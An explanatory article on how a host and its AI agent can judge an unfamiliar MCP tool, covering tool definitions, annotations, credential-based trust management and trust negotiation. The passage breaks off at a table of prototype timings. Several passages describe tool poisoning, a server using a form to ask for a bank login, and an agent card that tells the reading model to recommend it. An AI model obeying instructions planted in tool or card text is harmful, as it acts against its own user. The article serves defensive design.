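# How an AI agent should decide whether to trust a tool it discovers at runtime

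## The decision an agent faces when it finds an unfamiliar tool

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it carry out tasks for a user. The model alone only produces text, so to read a file, look up an exchange rate or enter a payment, the agent calls a tool, which is a function that another program runs and whose result returns to the model as text. Developers used to choose an agent's tools in advance. Agents now also find tools in the middle of a task, often from providers that neither the user nor the developer knows, and most of the information an agent has about such a tool is text that the provider wrote. A person or a program then has to decide whether the agent may use the tool and what data it may send.

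The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and about a year later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). In announcing the version dated 28 July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users, but it gives an idea of how much software now relies on the protocol.

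### Host, client, server and tool

The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, both examples from the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. A server is a program that offers tools and answers calls to them, either on the user's machine or on the provider's. The host creates a separate client for each server to handle the connection, and a remote server receives only what the host sends. Under the protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or look into other servers.

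Suppose a company's bookkeeper gives an agent a supplier's invoice and asks for the matching ledger entry. The agent can read the company's mailbox and write to its ledger, but it has no tool for turning an invoice into an entry. It searches a registry, a directory of servers, and finds an invoice-conversion server that nobody at the company knows. To use it, the agent would have to send the invoice and the company's tax number. The invoice shows what the company buys, from whom, at what price and which bank account it pays into. A fraudster with the tax number could try to pose as the company. The agent would also be writing whatever the server returns into the company's ledger.

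### From the list of tools to the result

Once the host has the server's address, its client sends a `tools/list` request. Earlier versions of MCP required a handshake first, but the July revision removed it, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The client may first send a `server/discover` request to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports, but this is optional. The server replies to `tools/list` with a definition of each tool, which includes at least a name and an input schema, and usually a description. The reply also includes a hint about how long the client may keep the list before fetching it again, which is five minutes in the official example.

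The host then puts these definitions into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. If there are only a few tools, the host can load every definition at the start of a conversation. Hundreds of definitions would take up context needed for the task. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's client guidance, loading every definition up front takes about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while loading them on demand takes about 2,000. To load on demand, the host gives the model a small search tool and provides a candidate's full definition only after the model has searched for it. The host can also wait to connect to a server until the model determines that the task requires it. In that guidance the host still keeps its own list of available servers, whereas the bookkeeper's agent takes its candidate from a public directory.

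After reading the definition, the model may propose a call, but it doesn't execute anything itself. The proposal is structured output containing the tool's name and arguments. The host intercepts it, finds the client for the right server, and sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments. The server runs its function and returns a result, the host adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

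A server can also answer a call by requesting input beyond the call's original arguments. In an example on the *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification, a weather tool responds to a question about New York with a form asking for the user's GitHub username. The converter could likewise respond to the invoice with a form asking for the company's bank login.

The provider's text reaches the model at two points in this sequence, as a definition before any call and as a result after one. Both times it passes through the host, which could check, alter or withhold it. The model's proposed calls also pass through the host before they reach the server, so the host is the natural place to stop a call.

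### What a tool definition contains

The invoice converter might come with a definition like this one, which is harmless:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_invoice",
  "title": "Invoice converter",
  "description": "Turns a supplier's invoice into a ledger entry.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Full text of the invoice"
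      },
      "tax_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Tax number of the paying company"
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice", "tax_number"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The `name` is what the model uses to call the tool. It has to be unique only within one server, so a second server may offer its own `convert_invoice`, and a host that combines the two must be able to tell them apart. The `title` is for display to people. The `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does, and the model relies on it to decide whether the tool fits the task. The `inputSchema` specifies the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. A definition may also include icons and an `outputSchema` for the structure of the result. Each argument in the `inputSchema` has its own free-text description, which the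 model also reads.

Annotations are hints about a tool's behaviour. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the maintainers explained the four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches outside. A provider can remove that assumption with a few words. A host might run a read-only tool without asking the user, so if the host believed the last line of the converter's definition, the bookkeeper would never see a confirmation prompt.

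### Separate questions about one tool

Deciding whether to trust a tool involves several questions that need different evidence, and one of them is who provides the tool. A server normally reports its name and version with each result, but it can report anything. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes these fields as self-reported, unverified and meant for display and debugging, and advises developers not to rely on them for security decisions. A large accounting firm's name on a converter is therefore not evidence that the firm has any link to it. If the server is remote and uses an encrypted web connection, the host can verify the domain name it is connected to, but this mainly helps a company that already knows the firm's domain.

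A tool from a known provider may still not do what its description states. The host can check a result against the output schema, but this checks only structure, so a wrong amount in the correct field passes. Annotations do not prove what a tool does either, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. When the maintainers were debating annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The MCP post describes the outcome as a compromise in which every annotation is a hint, clients must treat it as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

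That rule makes trust in an annotation depend on trust in the server, but it doesn't specify how a client should decide which servers to trust. In practice, according to the same post, most clients trust any server the user installed and make no finer distinctions. This makes some sense as a rough proxy, since a person at least chose the server. But it doesn't help the bookkeeper's agent, because nobody installed the converter. If connecting to a server counted as installing it, the agent could make a server trusted just by connecting to it, when it should have a reason to trust the server before connecting.

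A tool that converts invoices correctly today may not do so tomorrow. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change, and a server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients. Delivery is not guaranteed, so the Model Context Protocol guide recommends that clients also fetch the list again with `tools/list` at intervals. Both methods reveal only changes to a tool's definition, and the provider of a remote server can replace the program behind `convert_invoice` without changing its definition.

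The agent also needs to consider what the provider will learn from the call, because even an honest, accurate tool can be a bad choice. The converter's operator receives the invoice and the tax number whether or not the returned entry is right, and the company cannot get them back. A truthful read-only annotation means only that the tool changes nothing, so the operator may still keep the data. What the provider learns also depends on the agent's other tools. The maintainers say, for example, that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. An agent with access to the whole mailbox could end up sending the converter far more than one invoice.

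The remaining question, whether the description is safe to read at all, arises before the others because the agent has to read the definition to decide about the tool. Language models follow instructions they find in text, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones somebody else planted there. An attacker can exploit this through tool poisoning, which means placing instructions in a tool definition so that the model acts against its user. A poisoned tool can cause harm even if the agent never calls it, because the model may already be following the attacker's instructions when it starts to evaluate the tool.

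A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee good answers to the others. The accounting firm may be who it claims to be and still keep tax numbers longer than its customers would like. An anonymous hobbyist's converter that runs on the company's own machine without network access does not reveal the invoice to anyone, but its arithmetic still needs checking.

### Trust, authentication and authorisation

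Trusting a party here means relying on it where it could do harm, which is how security engineers have long used the word. They call a component trusted if its failure can break the security of the system, and trustworthy if it comes with evidence that it will not fail. "Trusted" therefore describes how exposed the relying party is, not how reliable the component is. If the agent sends the converter the tax number, the company is trusting the converter, whether or not anybody has checked it.

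Authentication and authorisation are narrower than trust. Definitions collected by ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, describe authentication as verifying an identity that an entity claims, and authorisation as granting rights, such as a right of access. Authentication could establish that the converter belongs to a certain firm, but not that the firm is competent or honest. Authorisation could give the converter a right to read one invoice, and the grant would be just as valid if the converter misused what it read.

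The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Authorization* (2026) specification defines an optional framework for how a client gains access to a restricted server. The client obtains an access token from an authorisation server and includes it in every request. The token is a piece of data that represents a granted permission, and the MCP server must check that it is valid and intended for that server. The framework's name can mislead, because it protects the server and its data from clients without permission, whereas the bookkeeper's company is worried about what the server will do with the client's data.

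The July revision gives clients some checks of their own. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that one host may deal, through its clients, with many servers, which may belong to different organisations and depend on different authorisation servers. Clients must now check any issuer named in an authorisation response against the one they expected, and they must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. Tabata values these changes because they make the relationships between the parties explicit and verifiable. The checks make it harder for an attacker to trick a client into sending a login code to the wrong place, but a dishonest converter with a properly run authorisation server would pass them all.

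The host and its user decide whether to trust an unfamiliar tool. The principles of the Model Context Protocol call for the user's explicit consent before a host invokes any tool, and say that users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. The maintainers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so a host that lets its agent connect to unknown servers needs its own procedure for deciding which ones are acceptable.

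Computer scientists worked on such procedures long before language models could call tools, in three partly overlapping fields. Researchers in trust management, which took shape in the mid-1990s, studied how to check whether the signed statements accompanying a request prove that it complies with a stated policy. The company's policy, for example, might accept only converters that a recognised auditor has certified. Researchers in trust negotiation noted that such statements can themselves be sensitive, and studied how two strangers can disclose them step by step. The company could then withhold its tax number until the converter had shown its certificate. Researchers in service discovery studied an earlier stage, when a program must use published descriptions alone to find a service that does what it needs and choose among several that claim to.

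## Trusting a stranger by credentials and policies

Suppose the invoice converter can show the host an auditor's signed statement that it handles invoices properly. This evidence comes from someone other than the provider, but the host still needs a rule for deciding whether it is enough. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) called this the trust management problem and argued that programs should stop solving it piecemeal. In the paper's example of a bank, the rule that a certain number of officers must approve a loan is a policy, and an employee's proof that he is one of those officers is a credential. The bank must also specify whose proofs of this kind it accepts.

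A credential is a statement about its holder, digitally signed by an issuer. The issuer signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A policy can therefore use a public key to identify the key's owner.

A compliance checker makes the decision. This program takes a request *r*, a policy *P* and a set of credentials *C*, and determines whether *C* proves that *r* complies with *P*. It doesn't depend on application-specific concepts such as loans or invoices, so many applications can share it, and specialists can prove it correct once for all of them.

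In the bank's case, a stranger asks for a resource and its owner runs the check. The same scheme fits the bookkeeper's agent, even though the agent makes the first contact, because the invoice is the company's resource and the company must decide whether the converter may receive it. The company writes the policy, the converter supplies credentials, and the host runs the checker.

### Names, permissions and properties

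Most certificates in 1996 stated only who owned a key. A program that received one had to check the signature, extract the owner's name and then look up in its own records what that person was allowed to do. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) explains that this fails between strangers because a name is useful for looking up what one already knows about somebody, and on first contact there is nothing to look up.

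Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy built PolicyMaker, which attached permissions directly to keys. A company could authorise a key to sign purchase orders of up to $500 on its own, or up to $5,000 with a second authorised signature, without recording who owned either key. Computer scientists call this kind of credential a capability.

Capabilities are awkward when the issuer doesn't know what its statement will be used for. *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) describes a bookshop that wants to give students of a nearby university a discount. With capabilities, the university would have to grant each student the discount separately for every shop that offers one, or maintain a special key for each group of students. It is much simpler for the university to certify once that someone is a student and let each shop decide what to offer students. An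 auditor of invoice converters is in the same position as the university, because it cannot know every company that may want to send an invoice.

| Kind of credential | What it could state about the converter | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | This key belongs to Brightledger Ltd | An opinion of Brightledger |
| Capability-based | This key may receive the company's invoices | An issuer with authority over those invoices |
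| Property-based | The owner of this key passed an invoice-handling audit | A rule about which audits count, and for what |

### Delegation and chains of credentials

The company may never have heard of the converter's auditor, but it can still use the audit if it relies on an accreditation board to say which auditors are competent. Letting another party's statements count in one's own decision, for a stated purpose, is called delegation. The resulting chain runs from the company's policy to the board, then to the auditor, and then to the converter. PolicyMaker approves a request if it finds such a chain and the request meets every condition along it. The policy at the start needs no signature because it is the company's own.

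Delegation has to be explicit. If the company trusts the board and the board trusts an auditor, it doesn't follow that the company trusts the auditor. In SPKI/SDSI, a certificate design from the late 1990s, each authorisation names an issuer *I*, a subject *S*, a yes-or-no permission to delegate *D*, the authorised action *A* and a period of validity *V*. The checker combines two of them by this rule:

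```
(I1, S1, D1, A1, V1) + (I2, S2, D2, A2, V2)
    →  (I1, S2, D2, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2)

provided that S1 = I2, D1 = yes, and neither overlap is empty
```

Say the company lets its accountant decide who may receive its invoices during 2027, with permission to delegate. The accountant authorises the converter to receive one supplier's invoices from January to March, but not to delegate. Together, the two grants give the converter the company's authorisation for that supplier and those three months. Each link in a chain can only preserve or narrow what the previous link granted.

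According to Ellison et al., the original design instead limited the number of links in a delegation chain. The designers replaced that limit with the yes-or-no permission because nobody could predict the right number, and because limiting the chain's length doesn't stop one holder from authorising a thousand others. They also conceded that a holder without permission to delegate can still act on somebody else's behalf. So the converter could forward the invoice to a subcontractor even if its credential doesn't permit delegation.

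SPKI/SDSI also let each key owner define local names, so that "the board's auditors" has a definite meaning without a worldwide directory. The RT framework of Li and colleagues built on this idea with roles, which are sets of members defined by one party, such as everyone the board has accredited. A policy can refer to a role of a role, such as everyone certified by anyone the board has accredited, so the company can accept auditors it has never heard of. RT policies can also combine conditions and give roles parameters, such as a maximum amount.

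### A policy for the invoice converter

The company's policy might have four rules. Here *K* is the converter's public key, Northgate is the auditor, and the arrow means "if".

```
Policy
P1  may_receive_invoice(X)  ←  certified(X) and registered(X)
P2  certified(X)            ←  accredited(A) and A says certified(X)
P3  accredited(A)           ←  Board says accredited(A)
P4  registered(X)           ←  BusinessRegister says registered(X)

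Credentials
C1  Board says accredited(Northgate)
C2  Northgate says certified(K), valid until 31 March 2027
C3  BusinessRegister says registered(K)

Request
    may_receive_invoice(K)?
```

1. The host checks the three signatures and the expiry date. It also asks the server to sign a fresh random number with the private key that matches *K*, since anyone could have copied Northgate's statement.
2. From C1 and P3, the checker derives that Northgate is accredited.
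3. This result, together with C2 and P2, shows that *K* is certified.
4. C3 and P4 show that *K* belongs to a registered business.
5. Both conditions of P1 now hold, so the answer is yes.

Without C1, the checker cannot complete the third step and returns no. This means only that the credentials don't prove compliance, and the converter may still be good. If Northgate signed a statement accrediting another auditor, the checker would ignore it, because under P3 only the board's accreditations count.

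Someone also has to collect the credentials, a task PolicyMaker left to the application that called it. *Distributed Trust* (Ioannidis and Keromytis, 2004) explains that the checker was not expected to detect and fetch even a single missing credential. *Distributed Credential Chain Discovery in Trust Management* (Li, Winsborough and Mitchell) later developed methods to search for credentials scattered among different parties. The converter may also withhold a credential until the requester has identified itself, a problem that trust negotiation addresses.

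The parties must also mean the same thing by "certified". Northgate may have tested only the converter's arithmetic, while the company takes the word to cover confidentiality as well. The checker would return yes under either meaning. Li and colleagues proposed that credentials refer to a shared document that defines each term and explains when an issuer should use it. This gives each term a common meaning, as long as issuers follow the document.

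### When credentials are programs

Each of these rules fits on one line. PolicyMaker's credentials could be far more complicated, because each was a program that the checker ran. A program can express a condition such as "three of these four directors must sign" and respond to other credentials. *Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss, 1998) gives an example in which A and B will each approve an expense only if the other does. To avoid a deadlock, each program first records a conditional approval in a shared list. On the next run, each finds the other's conditional approval and adds an unconditional one.

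The checker therefore has to find an order in which to run the programs, perhaps several times each, that puts the policy's approval in the list. If the programs are unrestricted, this problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. The checker couldn't even tell, in general, whether a given credential would finish running.

Time limits make the problem decidable but not practical. Blaze and colleagues proved three restricted versions NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known for them. One proof uses a puzzle in which pairs of strings must be ordered so that the first halves, joined together, match the joined second halves. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), both halves give "abb" in that order, but the reverse order gives "bba" and "bab". If each credential contributes one pair and the policy approves only a match, a checker that finds the right order has solved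 the puzzle, which is NP-hard when there are many pairs.

The problem becomes tractable under three conditions together:

- Every program is monotonic, so additional evidence never makes it withdraw an approval. In symbols, if *A* ⊆ *B* then *f*(*A*) ⊆ *f*(*B*), where *A* and *B* are sets of recorded approvals and *f* is the program.
- Every program is authentic, which means that it records approvals only in its own issuer's name.
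- Every program is bounded. It runs in time at most proportional to *N*^*c* on an input of length *N*, and can record at most *m* different approvals, each of at most size *s*.

The checker can then run all *n* programs, including the policy, one after another instead of searching for an order. It repeats this *mn* times and never deletes an approval. That many rounds is always enough, because each step of a shortest proof must add a new approval, and *n* programs with *m* possible approvals each can add at most *mn*. For example, a policy and four credentials with two possible approvals each would take ten rounds, or fifty runs. The total time is O(*mn*²(*nms*)^*c*), which is polynomial for a fixed *c*.

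The algorithm approves every request that can be proved from credentials that meet the conditions, and rejects every request that has no proof. It guarantees nothing if the only proof depends on a credential that breaks the conditions. A checker also cannot verify in general that a program is monotonic, so a company that accepted programs from Northgate would be relying on Northgate's programming as well as its audits. RT avoids this by accepting only rules that translate into a restricted form of Datalog, a simple logical language for querying databases. Such rules can express the converter's policy, and the checker can always finish evaluating them in practical time.

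Monotonicity rules out some natural policies, such as "accept the converter unless somebody has revoked its certificate", because new evidence could then turn a yes into a no. The company can instead require a recent statement that the certificate is still valid. This is also safer, because an attacker who blocks that confirmation only causes a refusal, while blocking a revocation list would keep a bad certificate in use. The issuer has to decide how long each confirmation lasts, and Ellison et al. pointed out that this amounts to deciding how long others may act on a statement after the issuer knows it is false.

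### Seven years of experience

KeyNote, PolicyMaker's successor, replaced arbitrary programs with a small language of comparisons and pattern matching. It could also return graded answers, such as "restricted access", rather than only yes or no. In *Experience with the KeyNote Trust Management System*, the designers Blaze, Ioannidis and Keromytis looked back on seven years with both systems. They and others had used KeyNote to control encrypted network connections in the OpenBSD operating system, restrict access to web pages and pay vending machines from handheld computers. They concluded that a simple trust management system can meet the needs of most applications that control access. They had built many of these applications themselves, so their experience is better evidence that the approach works than that other developers would choose it.

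KeyNote's users most often asked for some form of revocation. When they needed help with a fault, the cause was almost always that their application had described the request incorrectly, with values that didn't match what the policy tested, rather than a problem in the policy language. A host could make the same mistake by asking the checker about "an invoice" and then sending the tax number with it. The checker would have approved a different request from the one the host carried out. KeyNote also only returned advice, which the application could ignore.

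### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on Northgate's statement proves that somebody with a particular private key signed this exact text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the key belongs to Northgate, which the company has to learn from another credential or in some other way. Even professional issuers sometimes misidentify a key's owner. Ioannidis and Keromytis recount that Verisign, a commercial certification company, once issued a validly signed certificate that falsely identified an unknown person as "Microsoft Corporation".

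Northgate may also be honest but incompetent. If the company relies on Northgate's accreditation, it is trusting the board's judgment, and the board may have examined Northgate's paperwork but never its tests. A longer chain adds parties who could be wrong, and the company can reduce this risk only by choosing its issuers carefully or by requiring independent issuers to agree. Blaze and colleagues gave an example of requiring agreement for email, where the recipient accepts a sender's key only if two separate chains lead to it.

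A signature also doesn't show that the signed text is harmless. Agents can advertise their services to other agents in documents called agent cards. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) note in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or instructions meant to influence the model that reads it. One card they found online included the statement that the agent it advertised "should be the top recommendation". A signature on that card would only have confirmed that the statement came from the card's publisher.

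### Credentials for tools and agents in 2026

Agent cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google released in April 2025 for delegating tasks between agents. Like a tool definition, a card contains a name and a description written by the provider. Version 1.0 defines fourteen fields for a card. Eight are required, and the signature field is optional. To sign a card, the provider first converts it to a standard layout, because the same data in a different order would produce a different signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 introduced the signature field and version 1.0 specified the signing procedure.

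The protocol recommends that clients check any signature they find, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this gives assurance only where agents choose to sign. The agent framework AG2 can verify freshly downloaded cards as well as those from registries and local caches. It accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so a provider can sign with both its old and new keys while switching keys.

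Public use of the cards is still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000. Their method would miss cards that companies share privately or list only in registries. They did not report how many of the 310 were signed.

Verifiable credentials are a more general format that lets the recipient check an issuer's signed claims without contacting anyone else. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) compares the three main options: SD-JWT VC, mdoc and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) data model. The W3C model specifies only a credential's structure and needs a separate signing method, so two programs that both support verifiable credentials may be unable to read each other's. *SMCP* (2026) proposes issuing verifiable credentials, or ordinary certificates,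 to agents and tools in MCP. Each would state who provides a tool, what the tool may do and which security requirements it meets.

Recent proposals also revive capabilities, mainly to limit the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a person sign a mandate listing the services an agent may deal with, the actions it may take, whether it may delegate them and when the mandate expires. This is close to the SPKI authorisation of 1999. The access tokens in MCP's own authorisation framework contain less. They show that a client may use a server but, as *AIP* (2026) points out, not who delegated the task to that client.

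Signing and checking credentials takes too little computing time to hinder their wider use. *Cartograph* (2026) proposes that an operator, rather than the tool's publisher, write and sign the description of each server. Under this scheme, signing 22 descriptions took less than 50 milliseconds and checking one took less than a millisecond. It is harder to find issuers who know something about a tool's behaviour and will sign a statement about it. Curated catalogues come closest to being such issuers. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) reports that Docker, which distributes packaged software, describes its MCP catalogue as a collection of verified servers. The company running the agent could add a rule that accepts Docker's listing as evidence, once it had found out what Docker verifies.

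Public registers on blockchains give larger numbers, but these count entries rather than endorsements. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 20,922 registered identities that listed an MCP service. An entry shows that the provider controls an identity, much as a web address does. MolTrust, a service described in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), has issued credentials to agents since March 2026, including some about their skills. It also indexes 44,355 agents from one of these registers, whether or not they have registered with MolTrust, so that figure is a poor guide to how many hold a credential.

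## Negotiating trust when both sides have something to protect

A compliance checker can only evaluate the credentials it receives. The invoice converter's provider may not want to show its audit certificate to every program that connects, and the company doesn't want to send its tax number to every converter that requests it. If each waits for the other to disclose first, the checker never receives any credentials.

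Around 2000, Winsborough, Seamons and Jones proposed trust negotiation in *Automated Trust Negotiation*. Two strangers disclose their credentials in steps, beginning with the least sensitive. In earlier systems, a person at the client had to decide which sensitive credentials to send, with no help in judging the server. In a trust negotiation, a program on each side makes these decisions by following its owner's policies.

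### A policy for each credential

In this model, every credential has its own access policy, which states what the other side must show before the owner discloses it. If the policy requires nothing, the credential is unprotected and its owner will show it to anyone. The two sides take turns sending credentials, and each may send only those that are unprotected or that the other side's disclosures have unlocked by satisfying their policies.

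Winsborough and colleagues explained why a single policy for all of a client's credentials would not work. Each time the server asked for a credential, the client would reply with the same counter-request. If the server also wanted to see something first, neither side could make the first disclosure.

*Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation* (Yu, Winslett and Seamons, 2001) calls a sequence of disclosures (*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ) safe if each *C*ᵢ is already unlocked when its owner discloses it. The negotiation succeeds if the sequence is safe and its last item is the resource the client originally requested.

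Policies must also be monotonic, as in PolicyMaker, meaning that adding credentials to a set that satisfies a policy never makes it fail. Further disclosures therefore can't lock something that is already unlocked. Negotiation adds another reason for this rule, because each party chooses what to show. If the company's policy were "accept any converter without a warning from its auditor", a converter that had received a warning could withhold it. Bertino, Ferrari and Squicciarini (2004), in *Trust Negotiation*, recommend checking such negative conditions directly with the issuer.

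### The invoice negotiation step by step

Suppose the company has a membership certificate from its chamber of commerce and a tax certificate with its tax number. The converter has Northgate's audit certificate, which describes its security measures in some detail, so the provider shows it only to business customers. In these policies, the arrow means "if the other side has shown", and "true" marks an unprotected credential.

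```
Company
  membership         ←  true
  tax number         ←  audit certificate

Converter
  audit certificate  ←  membership
  conversion         ←  tax number
```

The host requests a conversion, and the converter replies that it requires the tax number. Only one safe sequence leads from there to the conversion:

1. The company shows its membership certificate.
2. This satisfies the converter's policy for the audit certificate, so the converter shows that.
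3. The audit certificate unlocks the tax number, and the company sends it.
4. The converter now has what its policy for the service requires, and it performs the conversion.

Now suppose the company decides that its membership is sensitive too, and changes one line:

```
  membership         ←  audit certificate
```

The company won't disclose its membership until it has received the audit certificate, and the converter won't disclose the certificate until it has received the membership. Each holds the credential the other requires, but neither has an unprotected one to disclose first, so no safe sequence exists.

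Better negotiating software can't solve this unless the policies change. If the converter accepts it, the company could obtain another certificate that states only that its holder is a registered business, and show that certificate to anyone. Winsborough and Li, in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2006), point to another option, cryptographic protocols in which a party sends proof of an attribute in a form that convinces the recipient only if the recipient has the attributes required to see it. They left open whether such protocols can break every cycle.

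### Eager and parsimonious strategies

Even when a safe sequence exists, the two sides have to find it, and neither knows the other's policies at the start. Each therefore needs a strategy, a rule for what to send next and when to give up.

Under the eager strategy, each party sends every credential it is currently free to disclose. The client stops when the server's latest message unlocks nothing new. Winsborough and colleagues proved that this succeeds whenever success is possible and takes at most 2 × min(*c* + 1, *s* + 1) messages, where the client holds *c* credentials and the server holds *s*. In the invoice example, *c* is 2 and *s* is 1, so four messages are enough.

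The eager strategy discloses credentials that are irrelevant to the request. If the company also had an insurance certificate that it was willing to show to any audited server, it would send that with the tax number, even though the converter did not request it.

The parsimonious strategy starts with requests instead of credentials and works backwards from the goal. The converter requests the tax number, the company requests the audit certificate in return, and the converter then requests proof of membership. The company can show its membership to anyone, so the negotiation is now certain to succeed if both sides keep to the strategy. They start to disclose credentials only then, in the order of the safe sequence. Under the changed policy, the requests would form a cycle. The company could stop after 2(*c* + 1) requests, which is six here, and neither side would have shown a credential.

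In a parsimonious negotiation, each side discloses only what the next step requires, but the total disclosed can still be more than necessary. In an example from the paper, a service accepts either credentials *a* and *d* or credentials *b* and *c*. The client shows *a* and *b* to anyone, *c* only after seeing the server's *x*, and *d* only after seeing the server's *y*. The server will show *x* or *y* in return for either *a* or *b*. If the client begins with *a*, the server may answer with *x*. The client then has to show *b* and *c* as well, though those two alone would have been enough. The same problem arises if the client begins with *b* and the server answers with *y*.

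The requests also leak information. When the company answers a request for its tax number by asking for an audit certificate, it suggests that it has a tax number. Winsborough and colleagues acknowledged that such requests could reveal a great deal about which credentials a party holds. The eager strategy avoids this problem because a party reveals nothing about a credential until the other side has satisfied that credential's policy.

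### Strategies that work with each other

These guarantees apply only when both sides use the same strategy, and strangers have no particular reason to. Yu and colleagues noted that no two strategies proposed up to then could work together. They set out to find a large group of strategies from which each side could choose freely.

Their main tool is the disclosure tree. Its root is the requested resource, and below each item is a minimal set of credentials that satisfies that item's policy. A tree is full if every branch ends in an unprotected credential, and the authors proved that a full tree exists exactly when a safe sequence exists. The tree for the original invoice policies has a single branch:

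```
conversion
  └─ tax number
       └─ audit certificate
            └─ membership  (unprotected)
```

Under the changed policy, the audit certificate would appear again below the membership, and the branch would never reach an unprotected credential.

Each side learns the other's policies gradually and can extend the trees it knows about. A party following the disclosure tree strategy (DTS) sends just enough credentials and policies to leave the other side with at least one tree it can extend. It gives up only when it sees no tree that might still lead to success. The DTS family contains every strategy that discloses at least as much as DTS, meaning that in every situation, each message the strategy allows contains some message that DTS allows.

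Yu and colleagues proved two main results about this family:

- Any two strategies in it are compatible. If a safe sequence exists, the negotiation will succeed whichever members of the family the two sides use, and they can even switch between members along the way.
- The family is closed, which means that any strategy compatible with all its members is itself a member. If a company's software were too secretive to belong to the family, there would be some member with which it failed even though a safe sequence existed.

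Constructing every tree would take exponential time and memory, but some members of the family don't need to. A party using one of them, TrustBuilder-Relevant, sends only the unlocked credentials and the policies that are relevant to the request. A whole negotiation takes at most O(*nm*) computation, where *n* is the number of credentials and *m* is the total length of both sides' policies.

The results assume that both sides are willing to show their policies to anyone. This assumption turned out to undermine the privacy the negotiation was supposed to provide.

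### What a party's behaviour reveals

A safe sequence protects the credential but does not hide the fact that somebody has it. In Winsborough and Li's example, Alice and Bob visit the website of a property company called SwampLand. Bob has a certificate from the US tax authority stating that he has a low income, and his policy is to show it only to registered non-profit organisations. Alice has no such certificate. SwampLand asks both of them for proof of low income, though it has no good reason to.

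Bob's software replies with his policy, in case SwampLand can prove that it is a non-profit. Alice has no certificate, so her software has no policy to send and her negotiation fails. SwampLand can now infer that Bob has a low income and that Alice doesn't have the certificate, although neither disclosed a certificate and every step was safe by the usual definition. SwampLand can't prove either inference, but both will be right whenever people use the software honestly.

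A dishonest converter could probe the bookkeeper's company in the same way. It might ask for a certificate showing that the company is repaying its debts under a court-approved plan. A company that has one would reveal this by replying with its conditions for showing it, and the converter's operator could sell that information without converting an invoice.

Some researchers had suggested that Bob's software could act as if he didn't have the certificate, leaving it to chance whether the other side sent the right credentials. Winsborough and Li objected that this would make many negotiations fail needlessly. Their remedy is the acknowledgement policy, which they had introduced in *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation* (2002). It applies to an attribute, such as low income, rather than to a certificate, so people can adopt it whether or not they have the attribute. If Alice and Bob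 both discuss their income only with non-profits, both will ask SwampLand to prove that it is one, and SwampLand will learn only that both consider the subject private.

Yu and Winslett doubted that this would work in practice, because people with nothing to hide wouldn't bother with such a policy, so anyone who used one would look suspicious. Winsborough and Li replied that whoever defines an attribute should also publish a recommended policy for it, which software could then retrieve and apply automatically. The software would have to retrieve the policy for every attribute the other side asked about, since an observer might notice if it did so only for some. The reply is convincing only if most software retrieves and applies these policies by default.

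Their 2006 paper also replaced the old definition of safety with a stricter one. A strategy is safe if two negotiators who use it, and who differ only in credentials that a particular opponent has no right to know about, would send that opponent exactly the same messages, whatever the opponent tries. The eager strategy meets this definition, and so does a family of more selective strategies that use acknowledgement policies. The definition doesn't cover guesses based on statistics. If most members of a trade association were in financial difficulty, a company that showed its membership would still reveal that it was probably in difficulty too.

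### Prototypes and measured costs

Winsborough and colleagues built the first prototype, which used the eager strategy. Researchers at the University of Illinois and Brigham Young University then developed TrustBuilder, a more general system that other projects used as a component. One of these was *Traust* (2006), in which Lee, Winslett and colleagues built a broker that negotiates with a client and then issues it an ordinary password or certificate, so existing services could benefit from negotiation without any changes. In *Trust Negotiation as an Authorization Service for Web Services*, Olson, Winslett and colleagues used TrustBuilder to control access to a simulated share-trading service.

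| Prototype | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winsborough and colleagues | Eager negotiation ending with a check of a five-credential chain | 8–14 seconds |
| Lee and colleagues | Client shows one certificate | 2.77 seconds |
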